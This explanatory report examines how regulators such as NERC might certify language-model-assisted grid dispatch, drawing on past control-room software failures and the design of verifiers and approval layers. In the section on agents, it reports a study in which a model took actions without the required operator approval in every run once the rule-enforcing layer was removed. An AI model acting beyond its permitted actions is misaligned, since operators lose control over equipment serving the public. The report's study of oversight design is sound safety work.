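# What grid reliability regulators would require before certifying language-model-assisted dispatch

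## How grid dispatch works and where a language model would enter

An electricity grid stores very little energy, so power plants must produce what customers consume at every moment, without overloading any line or transformer. Dispatch is the real-time work of meeting both requirements. Dispatchers, in control rooms staffed around the clock, decide how much each generator should produce and which network actions to take, such as opening a circuit breaker, and give the instructions. Their main tool is the energy management system (EMS), software that collects measurements, estimates the state of the grid, raises alarms and sends commands.

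Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are new to grid control rooms. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes what it calls the first research effort to bring them into control-room decisions, and by 2026 several research groups had built assistants that run grid studies on request. An operator that wanted to use one in live operation would have to satisfy its reliability regulator. The word "certify" is slightly misleading here, because neither North America nor the European Union appears to have a certificate specifically for dispatch software. Regulators instead place separate requirements on the organization that runs the grid, on its tools and staff, and on its security and records, and the use of a language model would have to comply with all of them.

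### One five-minute cycle

PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia, has a dispatch cycle fairly typical of large American grid operators, though the details differ between them.

Dispatch begins with meters at substations and power plants, which report flows, voltages and breaker positions every few seconds. Some readings are missing or wrong, so the energy management system (EMS) passes them through a state estimator, a program that turns them into one consistent picture of the grid. This works because there are more readings than unknowns and because physics ties the readings together. If the meters at the two ends of a line disagree by more than the line's losses could explain, nearby readings usually show which meter is off. The estimator searches for the set of voltages whose implied flows best match all the readings, with more weight on the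 better meters. Under PJM's *Manual 11* (2025), a new solution is typically ready every minute. The estimator also needs to know which equipment is in service and the electrical properties of each line. If that information is wrong, the picture can be consistent but false, and the error carries into every later step.

Next, a contingency analysis program takes the estimated state of the grid, removes one element (a line, a transformer, a large generator), computes the resulting flows and voltages, and repeats this for each element on its list. Operators use it to check N-1 security, the rule that the grid must stay within its limits after the loss of any single listed element. California's grid operator has run about 2,200 such cases every five minutes.

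A small example shows what the rule costs. Suppose a city needs 400 MW. A distant plant offers that much at $20 per MWh over two identical lines, each able to carry 250 MW, and a plant beside the city offers power at $50. With both lines in service the distant plant could supply everything, 200 MW on each line, for $8,000 an hour. But if one line failed, the other would have to carry 400 MW. N-1 security therefore holds the distant plant to 250 MW, the local plant produces the other 150 MW, and the bill rises to $12,500. (Real lines often have a higher short-term rating, which loosens the limit somewhat.)

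Finding this cheapest secure answer for hundreds of plants is a job for an optimizer, which American operators call security-constrained economic dispatch. Stripped down, it solves

$$\min_{P,\,r}\ \sum_i c_i(P_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i P_i = D,\quad f_{\ell k}(P)\le F_{\ell},\quad \underline{P}_i\le P_i\le \overline{P}_i-r_i,\quad \sum_i r_i\ge R .$$

Here $P_i$ is the output of plant $i$, $c_i$ is its offered cost, and $D$ is forecast demand including losses. $f_{\ell k}(P)$ is the flow on line $\ell$ after contingency $k$ (with $k=0$ for the intact grid), and $F_\ell$ is that line's limit. Each plant's output must be at least the lowest level it can reach in the time available, and at most the highest level it can reach in that time minus the reserve $r_i$ it holds back. The reserves must total at least the requirement $R$. In the example, the second constraint limits the distant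 plant to 250 MW.

The real programs also price reserves and include many more constraints, but they keep the problem linear or nearly linear so that a standard method can solve it quickly. The linear form comes from shift factors, which measure how much one more megawatt at a given plant adds to the flow on a given line. At ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, a security analysis before each dispatch run supplies both the line constraints and the shift factors, according to its training material *Real-Time Market Operations* (2025).

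PJM runs its dispatch software every five minutes, aiming at a moment about eight to ten minutes ahead because plants need time to change their output. The dispatcher enters several different corrections to the demand forecast, and the software produces a solution for each. An operator or an automatic process then approves a solution, and the new targets go out to the plants. In 2019, when the software still launched a case every three minutes, PJM (2019) reported that a case took about 70 seconds to solve, another 20 to display and 2.5 to approve. When nobody approves a case, perhaps because a forecast looks wrong, a server has failed or a large plant has just tripped, the previous dispatch stays in force until an approved case replaces it.

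Demand keeps drifting between dispatch runs, and plants miss their targets. Automatic generation control corrects the resulting imbalance by comparing the grid's frequency with its nominal value (60 Hz in North America, 50 Hz in Europe) and adjusting the output of selected plants. ERCOT runs its version every four seconds and divides the correction pro rata among the plants that hold regulation reserve, without regard to price. When frequency falls to 59.85 Hz, some Texas resources respond even faster, within 15 cycles (a quarter of a second), and at 59.70 Hz relays start to disconnect customers who are paid to accept this. A language model that needs seconds to answer is probably too slow for these controls.

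Some of the work stays outside the automatic loop. Texas operators must instruct offline plants themselves when they want that reserve, and the five-minute optimizer does not decide which breakers to open. In most of Europe, plant owners set their own schedules. The grid company then corrects the result by buying balancing energy or by redispatch, which means changing planned outputs to relieve an overloaded line. The estimator and the N-1 check are much the same in Europe.

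### Who is in charge

In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale power markets and interstate transmission, and approves the mandatory reliability standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, writes those standards and enforces them under FERC's oversight. Six regional entities do much of the auditing on NERC's behalf. Texas is a partial exception because, as FERC notes in *RTO in America*, state authorities oversee ERCOT's markets, although the federal reliability standards still apply to its grid.

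NERC certifies organizations to perform three functions. A reliability coordinator watches a wide area and has final authority in an emergency. Its orders can range from starting a generator to cutting off customers, according to *The Fantastic Machine*, an industry guide by the software company Simple Thread. A balancing authority keeps supply and demand equal within its area. A transmission operator runs the lines and substations of a particular network. One company can hold several of these roles, and PJM holds all three. A language model that proposes generator outputs would affect the balancing function, and one that proposes switching would affect the transmission function, even if both proposals appeared on the same screen.

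In Europe, a transmission system operator (TSO) runs each high-voltage grid, and a national regulator, such as Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, supervises it. ENTSO-E, the European Network of Transmission System Operators for Electricity, is an association of these operators rather than a regulator, so it is not a European counterpart to NERC. EU law gives it tasks such as helping to draft the common technical rules, but it cannot fine a TSO or license its software.

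### Two kinds of software

Since an optimizer already sets the output of most large plants every five minutes, one might think that adding a language model changes little. The two programs are very different, though. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it, so that a whole text has probability

$$p(w_{1:T})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(w_t\mid w_{<t}).$$

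Nothing in that product refers to a line limit. In a small example from *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o for the combined power of three electrical loads. It got the active power (900 W) and the apparent power (913.2 VA) right, but gave the reactive power as 100 var, with nothing to distinguish that error from the two correct figures, which imply 154.7 var.

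GPT-4o was already an old model at the time of this test, and a current one would probably get such a sum right. The better argument concerns verification and repeatability, which don't depend on arithmetic skill. When a linear optimizer finishes, it reports either that no solution exists or that it has found the best one. In the second case, it also returns a set of prices that another program can use to confirm that no cheaper solution satisfies the constraints. Identical inputs and settings give identical outputs. A language model's proposal, however good, comes with no such proof, and rewording the request can change it.

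The optimizer's guarantee covers only the grid model that engineers gave it, which relies on linear approximations and estimated measurements. If a breaker is open in reality but closed in the model, the "optimal" dispatch may overload equipment. Still, engineers know in advance that the optimizer's answer will be a list of megawatt values within stated ranges. A language model can read free text and produce almost anything, which might make it useful in a control room but also makes it hard to approve.

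### Where a language model could enter

Rojas and colleagues argue that experts spend most of their time in grid studies preparing data, setting up cases, iterating and writing up, while the solver itself is fast and seldom the bottleneck. This is their synthesis of how engineers work, not a measurement, but it fits the dispatch cycle well. A language model would most naturally enter at the steps where a person now reads, searches or chooses.

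Sorting alarms would be the least intrusive use of a language model. A serious disturbance can trigger hundreds of alarms within minutes, and a model could group them and suggest a common cause. This would not send any commands out of the control room, but a summary that omitted a critical alarm could still do a lot of harm.

A language model could also help operators search procedures. Choi and colleagues counted 1,926 pages in NERC's standards alone, and they estimated a total of several thousand once regional rules, technical manuals and the utility's own procedures are included. A model that retrieves the relevant passages and then answers from them could save an operator minutes in an emergency. It would have to use the current edition of each document, and these can change often. PJM's Manual 11, for example, had reached revision 136 by October 2025.

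Errors matter more when the model proposes redispatch or switching to relieve an overload. Rojas and colleagues tested an agent of this type on 39 simulated contingencies that violated grid limits. It fully resolved 17 and cut the total size of the violations by 52.3%. That makes it useful for suggesting candidate actions, but far too unreliable for anyone to release its proposals unchecked.

Letting a language model set up optimizer runs is riskier than it looks. PJM's dispatcher enters corrections to the demand forecast before the software solves. A model that chose those corrections, or decided which line constraints to activate, would shift the output of many plants without setting any plant's output directly. If those choices were wrong, the optimizer would correctly solve a problem that didn't match conditions on the grid.

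The last role a language model could take is sending commands. Rojas and colleagues separate read tools, which fetch or compute information, from write tools, which change something in the world, and they want approval steps or similar safeguards in front of every write tool. This is a good distinction, but optimizer runs don't fit it neatly. Running the optimizer only computes a result, but if approval of that result is routine, choosing the inputs is close to issuing a command.

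### Agents, verifiers and three modes of operation

In dispatch, a language model agent is a language model that reads operating information, calls software tools and proposes actions. A verifier is conventional software that tests each proposed action against a grid model and fixed limits before any person or system can release it. This arrangement can tolerate an unpredictable agent as long as the verifier is predictable. Its guarantees depend heavily on the quality of the verifier's grid model.

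Permission checks limit what a language model can do without verifying that its actions are safe for the grid. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built an assistant for a TSO control room and tested it on a simulation of the Greek transmission grid. Their model can only choose from a fixed list of tools, within a fixed number of steps. An operator must approve any action with side effects, and every number on the screen comes from the underlying software. These rules held in all 1,416 test runs with four different language models. When the researchers removed the layer that enforces the rules, the same model acted without approval in all 45 runs that required it. That is strong evidence for putting the rules outside the model. But none of the four rules tests whether an action would overload a line, so an operator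 could approve a dangerous switching plan without breaking any of them. The assistant can run the simulation that would reveal the danger, but someone still has to require that a plan pass it before release.

NERC distinguishes three modes in which AI could take part in real-time operations. In decision support, the software provides information and recommendations, and the operator decides what to do and does it. In co-pilot mode, the software prepares specific actions, and the operator either rejects them or accepts and issues them. Both modes are advisory because a human decides and issues the command. In active control, the software can carry out actions itself, with or without final human approval.

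Most current plans for AI in the control room are advisory. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes decision support that would give operators recommendations in real time. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding tools with a similar purpose. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, found utilities using AI for tasks even further from dispatch, such as ranking maintenance work and forecasting demand.

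Choi and colleagues leave the final decision with a human because eGridGPT is not legally accountable and has no means of carrying out its own suggestions. A software connection would quickly give it the means, but would not make it legally accountable. Automation itself is no obstacle. Automatic generation control already adjusts power plants' output every few seconds without human approval, but it follows a fixed rule that engineers can write down and test.

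## Past control-room software failures and what they taught

If a verifier is to be the main safeguard around a language model in dispatch, it makes sense to ask whether one would have caught the worst failures so far. A verifier built on the EMS approves an action $u$ only if

$$h_k(\hat x,u)\le L\quad\text{for every }k\in K .$$

Here $\hat x$ is the estimated state of the grid, $K$ is the list of contingencies, $h_k$ is the model's prediction of flows and voltages after the action and contingency $k$, and $L$ stands for the limits. A dangerous action can pass this test because the data in $\hat x$ or $L$ are wrong, because $K$ omits the event that would cause the damage, or because $h_k$ leaves out physics that matters. Official investigations of four disturbances between 2003 and 2025 provide examples of all three failures.

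### August 14, 2003: a silent alarm system in Ohio

The blackout of August 14, 2003 cut power to an estimated 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. It started in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid and the Midwest ISO (MISO) was the reliability coordinator. Software failed in both control rooms that afternoon, for unrelated reasons. The fullest account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

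MISO's trouble began at about 12:15, when its state estimator produced a solution that fitted the measurements badly. A line owned by the utility Cinergy was out of service, but the estimator did not yet have an automatic link to update the line's status. An analyst corrected the status by hand and had a good solution by 13:00. To work on the problem, he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he went to lunch without switching it back on.

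MISO's staff noticed at about 14:40 and restored the trigger, but the estimator failed again. This time the unrecorded outage was the Stuart-Atlanta line in southern Ohio, in PJM's area, which had tripped on a tree at 14:02. A MISO operator mistakenly told the engineer that the line was in service, so the engineer spent another twenty minutes trying to fit the measurements to a model that still included it. A call to PJM established that the line was out. Contingency analysis ran again at 15:41, and full automatic operation returned at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade. The outage mattered only because the line's wrong status kept the estimator from solving, since losing the line had no significant effect on flows in FirstEnergy's area.

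FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing an event. New data piled up and overflowed the program's buffers, and operators received no more alarms. The rest of the EMS went on collecting valid measurements and passing them to MISO and to American Electric Power (AEP), a neighboring utility. At 14:41 the server that hosted the alarm program failed. A standby server took over all its programs, including the stalled one, and failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds. Chart recorders fed by the EMS drew flat lines at their last valid reading. The IT staff, alerted by automatic pages, restarted the first server and at 15:08 saw all the expected processes running. The alarms still weren't working, but the IT staff didn't check with the operators.

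The afternoon seemed uneventful to FirstEnergy's operators. AEP called at 14:32 to ask about a line that had tripped and reconnected itself, but FirstEnergy's staff had no record of it. When AEP called again at 15:19, a FirstEnergy operator answered that there was no problem because there had been no alarms. AEP's staff then dismissed their own recording as a fluke, although it was correct. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three 345 kV lines tripped after touching overgrown trees. No operator told the IT staff that "nothing seems to be updating on the computers" until 15:42, 88 minutes after the last valid alarm.

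FirstEnergy had been out of N-1 security since the first of those lines tripped at 15:05. NERC's criteria required it to restore that security within 30 minutes. FirstEnergy did not run a contingency analysis, and did not routinely do so.

Investigators reconstructed the afternoon from relay data, fault recordings, telephone transcripts, control-room logs and site visits. For the first 345 kV line, the relay data indicated the fault's location and a pattern typical of a short circuit through a tree, and a field team found the burned remains of a tree there. The Task Force then replayed the events in a power-flow model. The simulation showed no contingency violations before 15:05 and several just after. It also showed that cutting off 1,500 MW of customers around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 would have averted the wider blackout. The model had to be corrected because customers' equipment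 was absorbing far more reactive power (the part of alternating-current power that does no net work but strongly affects voltage) than the regional models assumed. Because many recorders did not share a common clock, investigators had to work out the order of events from thousands of separate data items.

NERC ordered FirstEnergy to run a full contingency analysis automatically every ten minutes, and MISO to finish the software that turns breaker positions into a current map of the grid. The Task Force also called for satellite-synchronized recorders, training in how to recognize misbehaving automation, and a rule barring IT staff from changing the effectiveness of a monitoring tool without the operators' knowledge and consent. It asked US and Canadian authorities to require annual independent testing and certification of every EMS and of SCADA, the layer that gathers measurements and sends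 commands. This recommendation is the closest this history comes to certification of dispatch software, but it apparently never became a requirement in that form.

An annual test may not have helped. FirstEnergy's alarm program had failed before, but the company described this way of failing as new, and a system that passes a test can still stall months later. FirstEnergy's EMS had no separate watchdog to raise an alarm when the alarm program stopped. Such a watchdog would have been cheaper than annual testing and probably more effective. NERC's later requirements on data quality and alarm monitoring address this gap.

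Accounts of the blackout also differed on what counted as a cause. The Register (2004) reported the silent alarm failure as one of the direct causes. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejected explanations such as "the alarm processor failed" and traced the causes to the decisions and omissions of people and organizations. A utility that gave "the language model failed" as an explanation could expect a similar rejection.

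A verifier using MISO's data would not have helped. MISO had a tool that predicted overloads on selected groups of lines, but after 15:05 the tool's model still had the first lost line in service, so it predicted no overload if the next line failed. A verifier using that model would have approved actions that relied on the lost line.

A verifier gives much better answers when its data is accurate. At 15:35 AEP asked PJM to curtail scheduled power transfers to provide 350 MW of relief for an overloaded line. Using a tool available that afternoon, the Task Force later calculated that this would have made little difference and that only heavy load-shedding around Cleveland would have worked. A verifier could have reported this while there was still some time to act.

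The three lines were carrying only 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings when they tripped, so no comparison of flows with ratings would have singled them out. An N-1 study needs no information about the trees, because it tests the loss of each line whatever the reason, but someone or something has to run it. A verifier that only tests proposals would have run no studies for most of that afternoon, because FirstEnergy's operators saw no problem and proposed nothing.

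### January 2019: a frozen measurement in Europe

The grid of continental Europe runs at a single frequency, so automatic generation control in each control area also has to keep the area's exchange with its neighbors on schedule. The controller works on the area control error,

$$\mathrm{ACE}=(P_{\text{measured}}-P_{\text{scheduled}})+K\,(f-50\ \text{Hz}),$$

where $P$ is the area's net export and $K$ (a constant here, not the contingency list) is the response expected of the area per hertz of deviation. A positive value means that the area is producing too much, and the controller reduces generation.

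At 13:25 on January 9, 2019, a telecommunication line between the Austrian substation St. Peter and the German substation Simbach failed, according to ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019). The measuring equipment transmitted a value only when it changed, so a lost connection looked the same as a steady reading. The controller at TenneT Germany, a transmission system operator, kept using the last value it had received, an export of 723 MW over four power lines to Austria. German wind production then fell from 34 GW to 4 GW, and the actual flow on those lines reversed to an import of up to 330 MW. The controller's figure was now off by about 1,000 MW, and it cut German generation to correct a surplus that did not exist.

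The controller had a backup measurement, but the equipment produced it by splitting the same reading in two, so the backup froze at the same value.

TenneT's screens showed the area as balanced. On the morning of January 10, staff at Amprion, another German transmission system operator, noticed that European frequency had been slightly low since the previous day. Together with the Swiss operator Swissgrid, they added up the control errors for the whole continent and got a positive number, which was inconsistent with a frequency below 50 Hz. They correctly concluded that some operator was feeding its controller bad data but couldn't tell which one.

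Two checks by TenneT's staff missed the fault. At 17:00 they compared the main value with the backup, and the two agreed. At 23:00 they telephoned all the neighboring operators to compare flows on every cross-border line. Those agreed too, because TenneT's staff used numbers from different meters than the ones that fed the controller. The next morning they compared the controller's inputs with the flows calculated in the EMS, found the difference, and at 09:37 corrected the fault, which had lasted 44 hours.

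In the meantime, at 21:02 on January 10, frequency had dropped to 49.808 Hz, the largest deviation since 2006. An automatic scheme in France cut off about 1,700 MW of industrial customers who had agreed by contract to be disconnected, and frequency recovered. By the time of the repair, clocks that count grid cycles were 84 seconds slow.

Accounts differed on how much of the drop the frozen meters caused. In its first statement, *Frequency drop in Continental Europe* (2019), ENTSO-E held that the bad measurement could not explain the drop. The later report blamed the measurement error combined with a swing that recurs every day, when power plants step to new schedules on the hour while demand changes smoothly. Eurelectric (2019), which speaks for the electricity industry, objected that this seemed to blame the market, when the frozen measurements were the actual cause.

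The figures partly support both sides. At its lowest, frequency was 192 mHz below normal, and the lasting deviation accounted for about 60 mHz of that. The hourly swing therefore contributed roughly 130 mHz, well above the 75 mHz that ENTSO-E proposed as its maximum. But the swing happened every evening, and this evening differed because the meters had frozen. The frozen meters may not explain the full 60 mHz. ENTSO-E's rule of thumb is that 27,000 MW of imbalance shifts frequency by one hertz, so an error of 1,000 MW would shift it by about 37 mHz.

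ENTSO-E recommended checking the backup arrangements for every cross-border measurement that feeds a controller and setting standards for detecting frozen values. It also found that the existing procedure had no criterion for lasting frequency deviations below 50 mHz, which is why this one could continue for most of a day before anyone started investigating. ENTSO-E's *Long Lasting Frequency Deviations* summarizes European operators' later joint work on prevention and detection.

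The fault was in the controller's measurement data, not the grid model. TenneT's state estimator drew on other meters and had the right flows throughout. Once the real flow had moved away from the controller's frozen value of 723 MW, a verifier could have raised the alarm on the first evening by comparing that value with the estimator's figure. If it had only tested actions against line limits, it would have approved every step, because lowering German output a little at a time need not overload anything. A verifier would therefore have to check the measurements behind a proposal as well as the proposal itself.

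A language model agent's verifier would also need its own source for those measurements. If both read the same feed, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right, as it was with TenneT's two copies.

### How often control-room software fails

Failures like these are common, although they rarely lead to blackouts. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations* cites 521 EMS events that companies reported between October 2013 and April 2019, or roughly eight a month. Reporting was voluntary, so the true number is probably higher. In the events above, MISO's estimator failure lasted just under four hours, and TenneT's measurement failure lasted almost two days.

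NERC first published its guidance on losing EMS functions in 2017 and revised it in 2020. NERC's *RSTC Agenda* (2024) lists a further version for approval by its technical committee in September 2024. NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announced two new cases in June 2026, one about a SCADA failover and the other about a loss of telecommunications due to poor oversight of contractors. These subjects are much the same as in the earlier failures. In Ohio, a failover transferred the stalled program to the standby server, and at St. Peter, a telecommunication line dropped.

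During each of these events, a verifier checking a language model's proposals may be working from old data or not working at all. With several hundred reports in under six years, an operator has to plan for this routinely. The safe response is for the verifier to reject proposals when its inputs are stale, so the control room must be able to run without the language model at short notice.

Outage counts miss a whole class of trouble, however. In the next two events the main problem was not a broken EMS.

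### January 8, 2021: the element nobody tested

At 14:04:25.9 on January 8, 2021, overcurrent protection opened a busbar coupler at the Ernestinovo substation in Croatia, Modern Power Systems reports. A busbar is the heavy conductor to which a substation's lines connect, and a coupler is the switchgear that joins two busbars. One busbar at Ernestinovo held the lines running north-west, to Žerjavinec and to Pécs in Hungary, and the other held the lines running south-east, to Bosnia-Herzegovina and Serbia. When the coupler opened, power that had been crossing the substation moved to neighboring lines, more equipment tripped, and within about a minute the grid of continental Europe had split in two.

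The two parts stayed separate until 15:08. Frequency fell in the north-western part, which had been importing power, and rose in the south-eastern part. Balkan Green Energy News' *How BiH, Croatia, Serbia TSOs reconnected two grid regions* (2021) reports that customers lost 233 MW of supply, a small loss for an event of this kind.

Operators had little reason to expect trouble from the schedules. According to ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021*, conventional and renewable plants in the region were producing close to their planned output. Once the coupler opened, operators had no time to intervene.

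Suppose two lines each bring 600 MW into one busbar, two lines each carry 600 MW away from another, and the substation itself consumes nothing. The coupler joining the busbars then carries 1,200 MW, twice as much as any of the lines. Losing one line leaves the other three connected to each other, but losing the coupler stops all flow through the substation. An N-1 study that removes only the four lines, one at a time, will miss the worst single failure.

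A busbar coupler is easy to leave out of a contingency analysis because power-flow programs commonly merge busbars joined by closed switches into a single point to save computing time. The coupler then disappears from the model, and the analysis can't test its loss unless an engineer represents it explicitly and adds it to the contingency list. At Ernestinovo, the operators' security calculations appear not to have included the coupler among their contingencies. If so, a result of "N-1 secure" was correct for the elements on the list but did not cover the coupler, which was the element that failed.

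The reconstruction went much faster than in 2003. ENTSO-E published initial information the same day and a time sequence a week later. Its *System separation in the Continental Europe Synchronous Area on 8 January 2021* (2021) shows that it had identified the coupler as the initial event by January 26. Event times recorded to a tenth of a second must have helped a great deal. The final investigation also reviewed the forecast and real-time security calculations and included a regional coordination center's analysis of what those calculations would have had to cover.

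ENTSO-E drew up recommendations to reduce the risk of further separations. The natural one for security calculations is to put heavily loaded couplers on the contingency list. A verifier needs the same list. Without that entry, it would have approved a dispatch that pushed even more power through Ernestinovo, even if it had more accurate measurements or a better solver.

One partial remedy doesn't depend on someone thinking of the right contingency. The coupler opened on overcurrent, so its flow was too high while the substation was still intact. If the EMS had held a limit for the coupler somewhat below the setting of its protection relay, an ordinary check of present flows might have given a warning. A regulator could reasonably ask for such a limit for every relay setting in the model, whether or not the element is on the contingency list. This would miss elements that are lightly loaded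 until another one fails, so those still have to be on the list.

### April 28, 2025: voltage in Spain and Portugal

At 12:33 on April 28, 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E (2026) calls it the most severe blackout in Europe in more than 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage. It reports that the final sequence began at 12:32:57 with the loss of 355 MW of generation, including wind and solar, in the province of Granada.

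In this case voltage rose, whereas most grid emergencies involve too little generation, too little line capacity, or voltage that sags under heavy load. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce reactive power, which pushes voltage up unless generators and other equipment absorb it. When voltage gets too high, power plants disconnect to protect themselves. If those plants were absorbing reactive power, voltage climbs further and more plants disconnect.

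According to ENTSO-E's (2026) summary, the expert panel's final report on the blackout lists several causes, namely oscillations, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, differing voltage-regulation practices, rapid output reductions, generator disconnections in Spain and uneven stabilizing capabilities. None of these is a software failure. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) describe the political argument over whether Spain's dependence on renewable energy had made the grid vulnerable, a claim that the Spanish government and some experts rejected. The panel's findings do not clearly support either side. Many of the plants that disconnected were wind and solar, but whether a plant absorbs reactive power, and at what voltage it trips, depends heavily on rules and settings.

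Operators had almost no time in the final phase, and their measurements may have made conditions look better than they were. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* reports, from manufacturers' data the panel collected, that many small solar inverters tripped on overvoltage at certain times that day, and that such inverters can do so even while transmission voltage is within limits. A transmission system operator usually can't see individual rooftop systems, but it sees demand rise when they switch off.

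The linear model used for economic dispatch has no variable for voltage, so a verifier built on it could not have detected the danger, even with perfect data and a complete contingency list.

A full alternating-current power flow does calculate voltages, but only for a settled state, so its results can mislead. In a made-up grid, the voltage limit is 110% of nominal and the voltage is now 107%. Three solar plants each hold the voltage down by two percentage points. If plant A trips, the study calculates 109%, which is within the limit, and the case passes. But suppose plant B's own protection disconnects it at 108.5% and plant C's at 110.5%. Then losing A also disconnects B, which raises the voltage to 111% and disconnects C, and the grid ends at 113%. The study correctly calculated the voltage after A's loss but left out the disconnections that would follow.

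A language model might propose switching in another line, which is a standard way to relieve an overload and can also help damp oscillations. But the line also adds reactive power, which raises voltage on a lightly loaded grid. A verifier that checked only flows would miss the voltage rise and score the action as an improvement.

To catch a cascade of this type, the verifier would have to simulate how the grid moves from second to second, using a model that includes the plants' control and protection settings. Such simulations exist, but they are slower than a power flow and accurate only if the settings are. Those settings may be hard to get. The panel that investigated the blackout received the data it needed from Portugal and France in good time, but it had great difficulty getting good data from several distribution companies and generators in Spain. Some of the Spanish data was still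 missing when the panel published its factual report in October 2025, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*.

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) gives the panel's recommendations for making Europe's interconnected grid more resilient. For a verifier, the most useful change would be to require plant owners to report their voltage-control and protection settings before anything goes wrong. If an official inquiry could not collect the relevant data in six months, a control room is unlikely to have it in its grid model when the verifier has only minutes to check a proposal.

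## What NERC certifies: organizations and their capabilities

After the 2003 blackout, the Task Force wanted annual testing and certification of every energy management system (EMS). NERC's certification program instead examines the organization that uses the EMS. Appendix 5A of NERC's Rules of Procedure, which contains the program's rules, describes certification as "not of a facility or system of equipment". NERC would need FERC's approval to introduce a certificate for dispatch programs, because FERC must approve any change to these rules. FERC's *Order on Compliance Filings* (2021), for example, approved changes to Appendix 5A.

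### How an organization gets certified

A company that wants to become a reliability coordinator, balancing authority or transmission operator applies to its regional entity. Once the regional entity accepts the application, it assembles a certification team of people from outside the company. A team for a balancing authority includes people from another balancing authority, the area's reliability coordinator, a transmission operator, the regional entity and NERC. The process should take at most nine months after the application is accepted, unless everyone involved agrees to a longer period and NERC approves it.

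The team first reviews documents. The applicant answers a questionnaire on how it will meet each applicable standard, and supplies its procedures, agreements with neighbors and training records. The team then visits the control room at least once. It interviews operators and managers, checks the operators' credentials, inspects the equipment and has the staff demonstrate their tools. The team would probably scrutinize a language model mostly during this demonstration, because it can ask an operator to use the model on the spot.

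After the visit, the applicant and the team try to fill any gaps. The applicant has about two weeks to comment on the draft report, and the regional entity can allow up to 180 days to resolve open issues. The regional entity then makes a recommendation and NERC decides. The new organization must start operating within 12 months or apply again. Before it takes over, it runs its control room in parallel with the existing operator for a trial period. California's grid operator did this in 2019, before it replaced Peak Reliability as the reliability coordinator for much of the American West.

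Certification does not require routine renewal. Regional entities audit certified organizations against the standards, typically every three years, but review their certification only when something important changes.

### When new software leads to a review

Appendix 5A lists the changes for which NERC and the regional entity should consider a certification review, including EMS modifications expected to materially affect the operators' situational awareness tools, functionality or machine interfaces. Situational awareness means knowing the present state of the grid and what could go wrong next.

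In practice, reviews have mostly followed bigger and more visible changes. The Midwest Reliability Organization (MRO), one of the six regional entities, lists its most common triggers for a review in *Organization Certification*: replacing a SCADA or EMS, relocating a control center, and changing the area an organization operates. Adding a language model to an existing EMS is none of these, so whether it would trigger a review depends largely on how people read the words "modification" and "materially".

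Redwater is a fictional balancing authority with a peak demand of 6,000 MW and a conventional five-minute optimizer. It wants to add a language model agent that reads alarms, weather reports and outage notices. The agent would draft instructions to offline plants and choose corrections to the demand forecast. A verifier would test each proposal, and a dispatcher would approve it.

Redwater could argue that it isn't modifying its EMS, because the agent runs on a separate server, reads a copy of the data and shows its suggestions in its own window, leaving the vendor's EMS code unchanged. This argument looks weak for the forecast corrections, since they go into the optimizer and change the output of many plants. It is much stronger for an agent that only summarizes alarms. But a dispatcher who reads the summary first, and the alarm list only when there is time, has in effect a new situational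 awareness tool. The trigger is worded in terms of changes to the EMS, although the risk comes from how much operators depend on the new tool.

Another difficulty is that someone has to tell the regional entity. MRO asks organizations that are planning a change to complete a request form and a preliminary questionnaire. ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) describes a broader duty to report changes in registration, ownership, corporate structure "or similar matters" that affect an organization's responsibilities. ReliabilityFirst, the regional entity for much of the mid-Atlantic and the Great Lakes area, wants 30 to 60 days' notice of such changes. A new assistant in the control room doesn't obviously count as a similar matter. If Redwater judged in good faith that the effect was immaterial, the regional entity might first hear of the agent at the next audit.

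If Redwater does report it, the regional entity and NERC decide together whether to hold a review, and NERC makes the final decision. They also set the review's scope, which normally depends on what changed. Redwater can propose a narrow scope, but they don't have to accept it.

### What the review team could ask Redwater

A sensible team would first ask for a demonstration with bad data, such as a frozen meter, to check what the dispatcher sees and whether the agent's summary shows that the reading is old. The team has a firm basis for asking, because Redwater needs a procedure for judging the quality of its real-time data anyway.

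The team could then ask Redwater to switch the agent off. NERC's standard EOP-008 requires a balancing authority to have a plan for losing its main control center and to restore its functions elsewhere within two hours. If the backup center doesn't have the agent, dispatchers must show that they can choose forecast corrections and call on offline plants by themselves. Some of them might be out of practice after two years of accepting the agent's suggestions, so the team could reasonably ask for records of shifts worked without the agent.

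If the agent groups 300 alarms into four summaries, the team could also check whether the dispatcher can still reach the full list and whether a failure of the alarm program still produces a warning that doesn't pass through the agent. Interviews with operators would help show which screen they actually look at.

No reliability standard sets a maximum error rate for software that proposes dispatch actions, requires the vendor to disclose training data or test results, or requires Redwater to show that its language model is better than another. The team may not need to ask about these matters, but it could, and Redwater would be wise to have answers. Because the team's task is to determine whether Redwater can meet the standards, a concern not tied to a requirement would probably end up as a recommendation.

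Revoking Redwater's certificate after an unfavorable review would also be impractical, because Redwater already balances supply and demand for its area and nobody else would be certified to do so. Redwater would probably postpone the agent or restrict it to fewer tasks instead.

### Standards for data, analysis and alarms

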